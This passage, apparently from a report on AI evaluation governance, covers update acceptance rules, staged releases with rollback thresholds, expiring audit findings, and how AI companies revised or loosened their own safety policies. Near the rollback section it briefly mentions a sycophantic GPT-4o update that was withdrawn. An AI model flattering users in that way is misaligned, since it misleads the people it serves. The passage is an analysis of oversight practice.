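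Comparing only with the original also lets a developer lose later gains. If the fifth version reached 97%, the sixth could fall to 93% and still pass. The railway could instead compare each new version with the best one so far, although the best score is usually partly luck. Either way, it has to keep the old version running and test both versions on recent questions, because comparing against an old score on old questions would not be fair.

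Many manufacturers get FDA approval for a device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the FDA says they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. This keeps unreviewed updates that make the older device worse from lowering the standard for the new one. It does not prevent a decline over several generations of devices, each approved by comparison with the one before.

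### The BRIDGE acceptance gate

A stricter approach is to accept an update only if it is clearly better. Sunaryono, whose experiments showed how often selection produces false improvements, designed a rule called BRIDGE for this purpose. It works in four steps:

1. Divide the labelled data that the models have not trained on into three parts.
2. Choose the best candidate on two of the parts and score it on the third. Repeat until each part has served once for scoring.
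3. Combine the three sets of results and resample them 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies.
4. Accept the update only if the gain exceeds half a point in about 95% of the resamples.

The second step stops a candidate from benefiting from luck on the cases used to choose it. The last two steps reject gains that are small or uncertain.

Sunaryono tried the rule on 12 medical prediction tasks, using net benefit, which counts the patients correctly flagged and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. If doctors would treat anyone with a risk of at least 10%, each false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a correct flag. An update that correctly flags 12 more patients per 1,000 and adds 45 false alarms gains 12 − 45/9 = 7 per 1,000. The required margin was 5 per 1,000, so this update would pass if the estimate was precise enough.

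Accepting every apparent gain led to updates that were either no better than the old model or worse in 20.0% of cases. With BRIDGE, the figure was zero, and in the four non-medical collections it was between 0.5% and 1.7%. The updates BRIDGE accepted also had an average gain 1.8 to 3.1 times as large, partly because the rule rejects small improvements, including real ones.

The medical result is promising, but the 12 tasks offer limited variety because eight came from two American health surveys. When Sunaryono treated each of the six data sources as one unit, the confidence interval for the reduction no longer excluded zero. The tests were also retrospective, and the final judgement used cases set aside from the same datasets, so they provide little evidence about drift. BRIDGE compares each update with the model in use, not with the original. Requiring every update to show a gain makes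 slow decline less likely, but an occasional comparison with the original would still be an easy check.

### A standard method instead of a standard pass mark

Rules for updates don't settle what the tests should measure. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework (TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation") leaves that to each organisation. An organisation starts with its own objectives and works through four stages to design an assessment for its system. NIST compares this assessment to an athletics competition with several events. Evaluators put the system through Events and use Tools to produce data on Blocks, which relate to the qualities the organisation wants to measure.

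For the railway, one Event might be a simulated evening of cancelled trains, with staff playing the passengers. The Tools could include a program that checks refunds against the ledger and a questionnaire for the staff. These would produce data on Blocks such as correct payments and clear advice. If the railway later decided to let the assistant answer questions about lifts, it could add an Event with wheelchair users and keep the rest.

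ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this with one-size-fits-all tests. NIST wants the framework to work for anything from a statistical classifier to an agent, which no single pass mark could do. A method also goes out of date more slowly than a benchmark. But two companies can both follow the framework and produce results that nobody can compare, and a company could choose easy Events. The framework is therefore more useful to a buyer who wants to know whether a system works than to a regulator who needs to stop a seller from releasing one that doesn't. The draft was open for comments until October 6, 2026.

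### Evidence with an expiry condition

Approval rules should also state when to stop relying on test and audit results. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind it no longer holds. This applies at every AI Assurance Level, because even a thorough audit describes the company only as it was when audited.

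Approval rules that allow for change would match the type of check to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, such as the model's behaviour and the settings of the system around it.

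An expiry condition is most useful when somebody can check it without repeating the whole evaluation. Take the railway's requirement that at least 40% of the messages its assistant flags as urgent really are urgent. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, the assistant meets this requirement only while at least 6.9% of all messages are urgent. At that point it flags about 15.5% of messages:

share flagged = 0.9 × 6.9% + 0.1 × 93.1% ≈ 15.5%

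The railway can count flags every day without knowing which are correct, so it could make the test result expire if the share of flagged messages falls below 15.5% for a month. This condition would not detect a fall in sensitivity or specificity, so the railway would also need to retest after events such as a new model version, a new tool or a change in the refund rules. A fixed end date would help with changes nobody noticed.

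Banks have long reviewed their models both on a schedule and when the models change. From 2011 until they revised their guidance on model risk in 2026, US regulators asked banks to review each model at least once a year and to validate any material change. Unlike medical device makers, banks did not need a regulator's approval for each change, but examiners could ask to see the reviews.

### Staged release and the rollback rule

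A developer can also limit the harm from a wrong decision by releasing an update to a few users first. This works best if the developer decides in advance what result would make it go back to the old version.

Suppose the railway's assistant has 100,000 conversations a day, and one serious error per 1,000 is acceptable. The railway gives a new version to 1% of passengers, has staff check the first 1,000 conversations, and returns to the old version if they find three or more serious errors. A version with the acceptable error rate has about an 8% chance of failing this check. A version with five serious errors per 1,000 would harm about five passengers during the check and has an 88% chance of failing it. That version would make about 500 serious errors on the first day if the railway gave it to everyone.

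Users in the early stage need to resemble the later ones. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted to assess its capabilities, then released it to the public on July 9. That kind of preview can show a model's capabilities, but selected partners are a poor sample for learning how it affects lonely teenagers.

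The stage must also last long enough for the harm to appear. In an international research agenda, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for real-world trials of AI's effects on mental health, with a gradual rollout as in clinical trials. A week-long trial might reveal wrong refunds but not growing dependence on a chatbot.

Rollback has limits too. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update because it controlled the servers and still had the previous version. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, and restoring an old version doesn't recover money that an agent has already paid out.

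### When the developer revises its own criteria

A developer that can revise its own criteria can also loosen them when a product is about to fail. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a well-documented case because the company publishes each version. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026 in its revision log.

The company made several revisions when a requirement had become inconvenient. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late, and extended the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025 it widened the group of insiders that its next security standard did not have to protect against, and began applying that standard the same month. In February 2026 it dropped the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, two weeks after ruling out, with difficulty, that Claude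 Opus 4.6 could do so. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, on the pace of AI progress.

Each of these changes may have a good reason behind it. Anthropic said, for example, that a longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality evaluations. But when the company that benefits from a change also decides whether to make it, an outsider can't easily tell whether the change fixes a problem with the rules or just makes them easier to meet.

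The biggest change in version 3.0 was that it removed Anthropic's implied obligation to pause. Under the old policy, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable, so it would have had to pause if it could not take those measures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the new version dropped this commitment and turned some of the strictest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had and later clarified that it remains free to pause.

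Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Quick tests of biological knowledge could no longer settle how high the risk was, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company could not meet some of the later requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

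Much of this was a response to competition. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

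Other companies have moved in the same direction. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence available by June 3. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Google DeepMind's chief executive has suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation, according to Semafor.

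Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. The grades therefore partly reflect their views. The finding about pledges is more reliable because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

The competitive argument has some force, because a careful company's pause may not make anyone safer if a careless one takes the lead. But when each company makes its standards depend on its rivals, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. If four companies each promise to pause only if the other three do, all four can keep their promises without pausing.

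#### Limits on self-serving revisions

One reply to the objection is to fix the rules for revision in advance. Anthropic had such a rule. According to Williams and Freund, the first version of its policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any rival about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using the exception. So a rule about revisions offers little protection if the company can change the rule as easily as the criterion. It might help to apply looser criteria only to models whose training begins at least six months after the change, so that a company could not use them to approve a model that was about to fail.

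Another reply is that companies can publish their reasons. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. They came to view version 3.0 more favourably, partly because it requires regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models and the reasons for continuing. Publication also let critics notice that the new version had dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. But the company still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Readers could judge a revision better if the company tested its next model against both the old and new criteria and published the results.

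Approval by someone outside the company is the strongest of these protections because it can block a revision, not just expose it. The FDA can refuse a weaker plan. Anthropic has taken a smaller step. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers. These powers do not let it veto changes to the thresholds.

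*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. A common body could ease the competitive problem, since a stricter criterion would apply to all its members. But if the members controlled the body, they could also agree to loosen the criterion.
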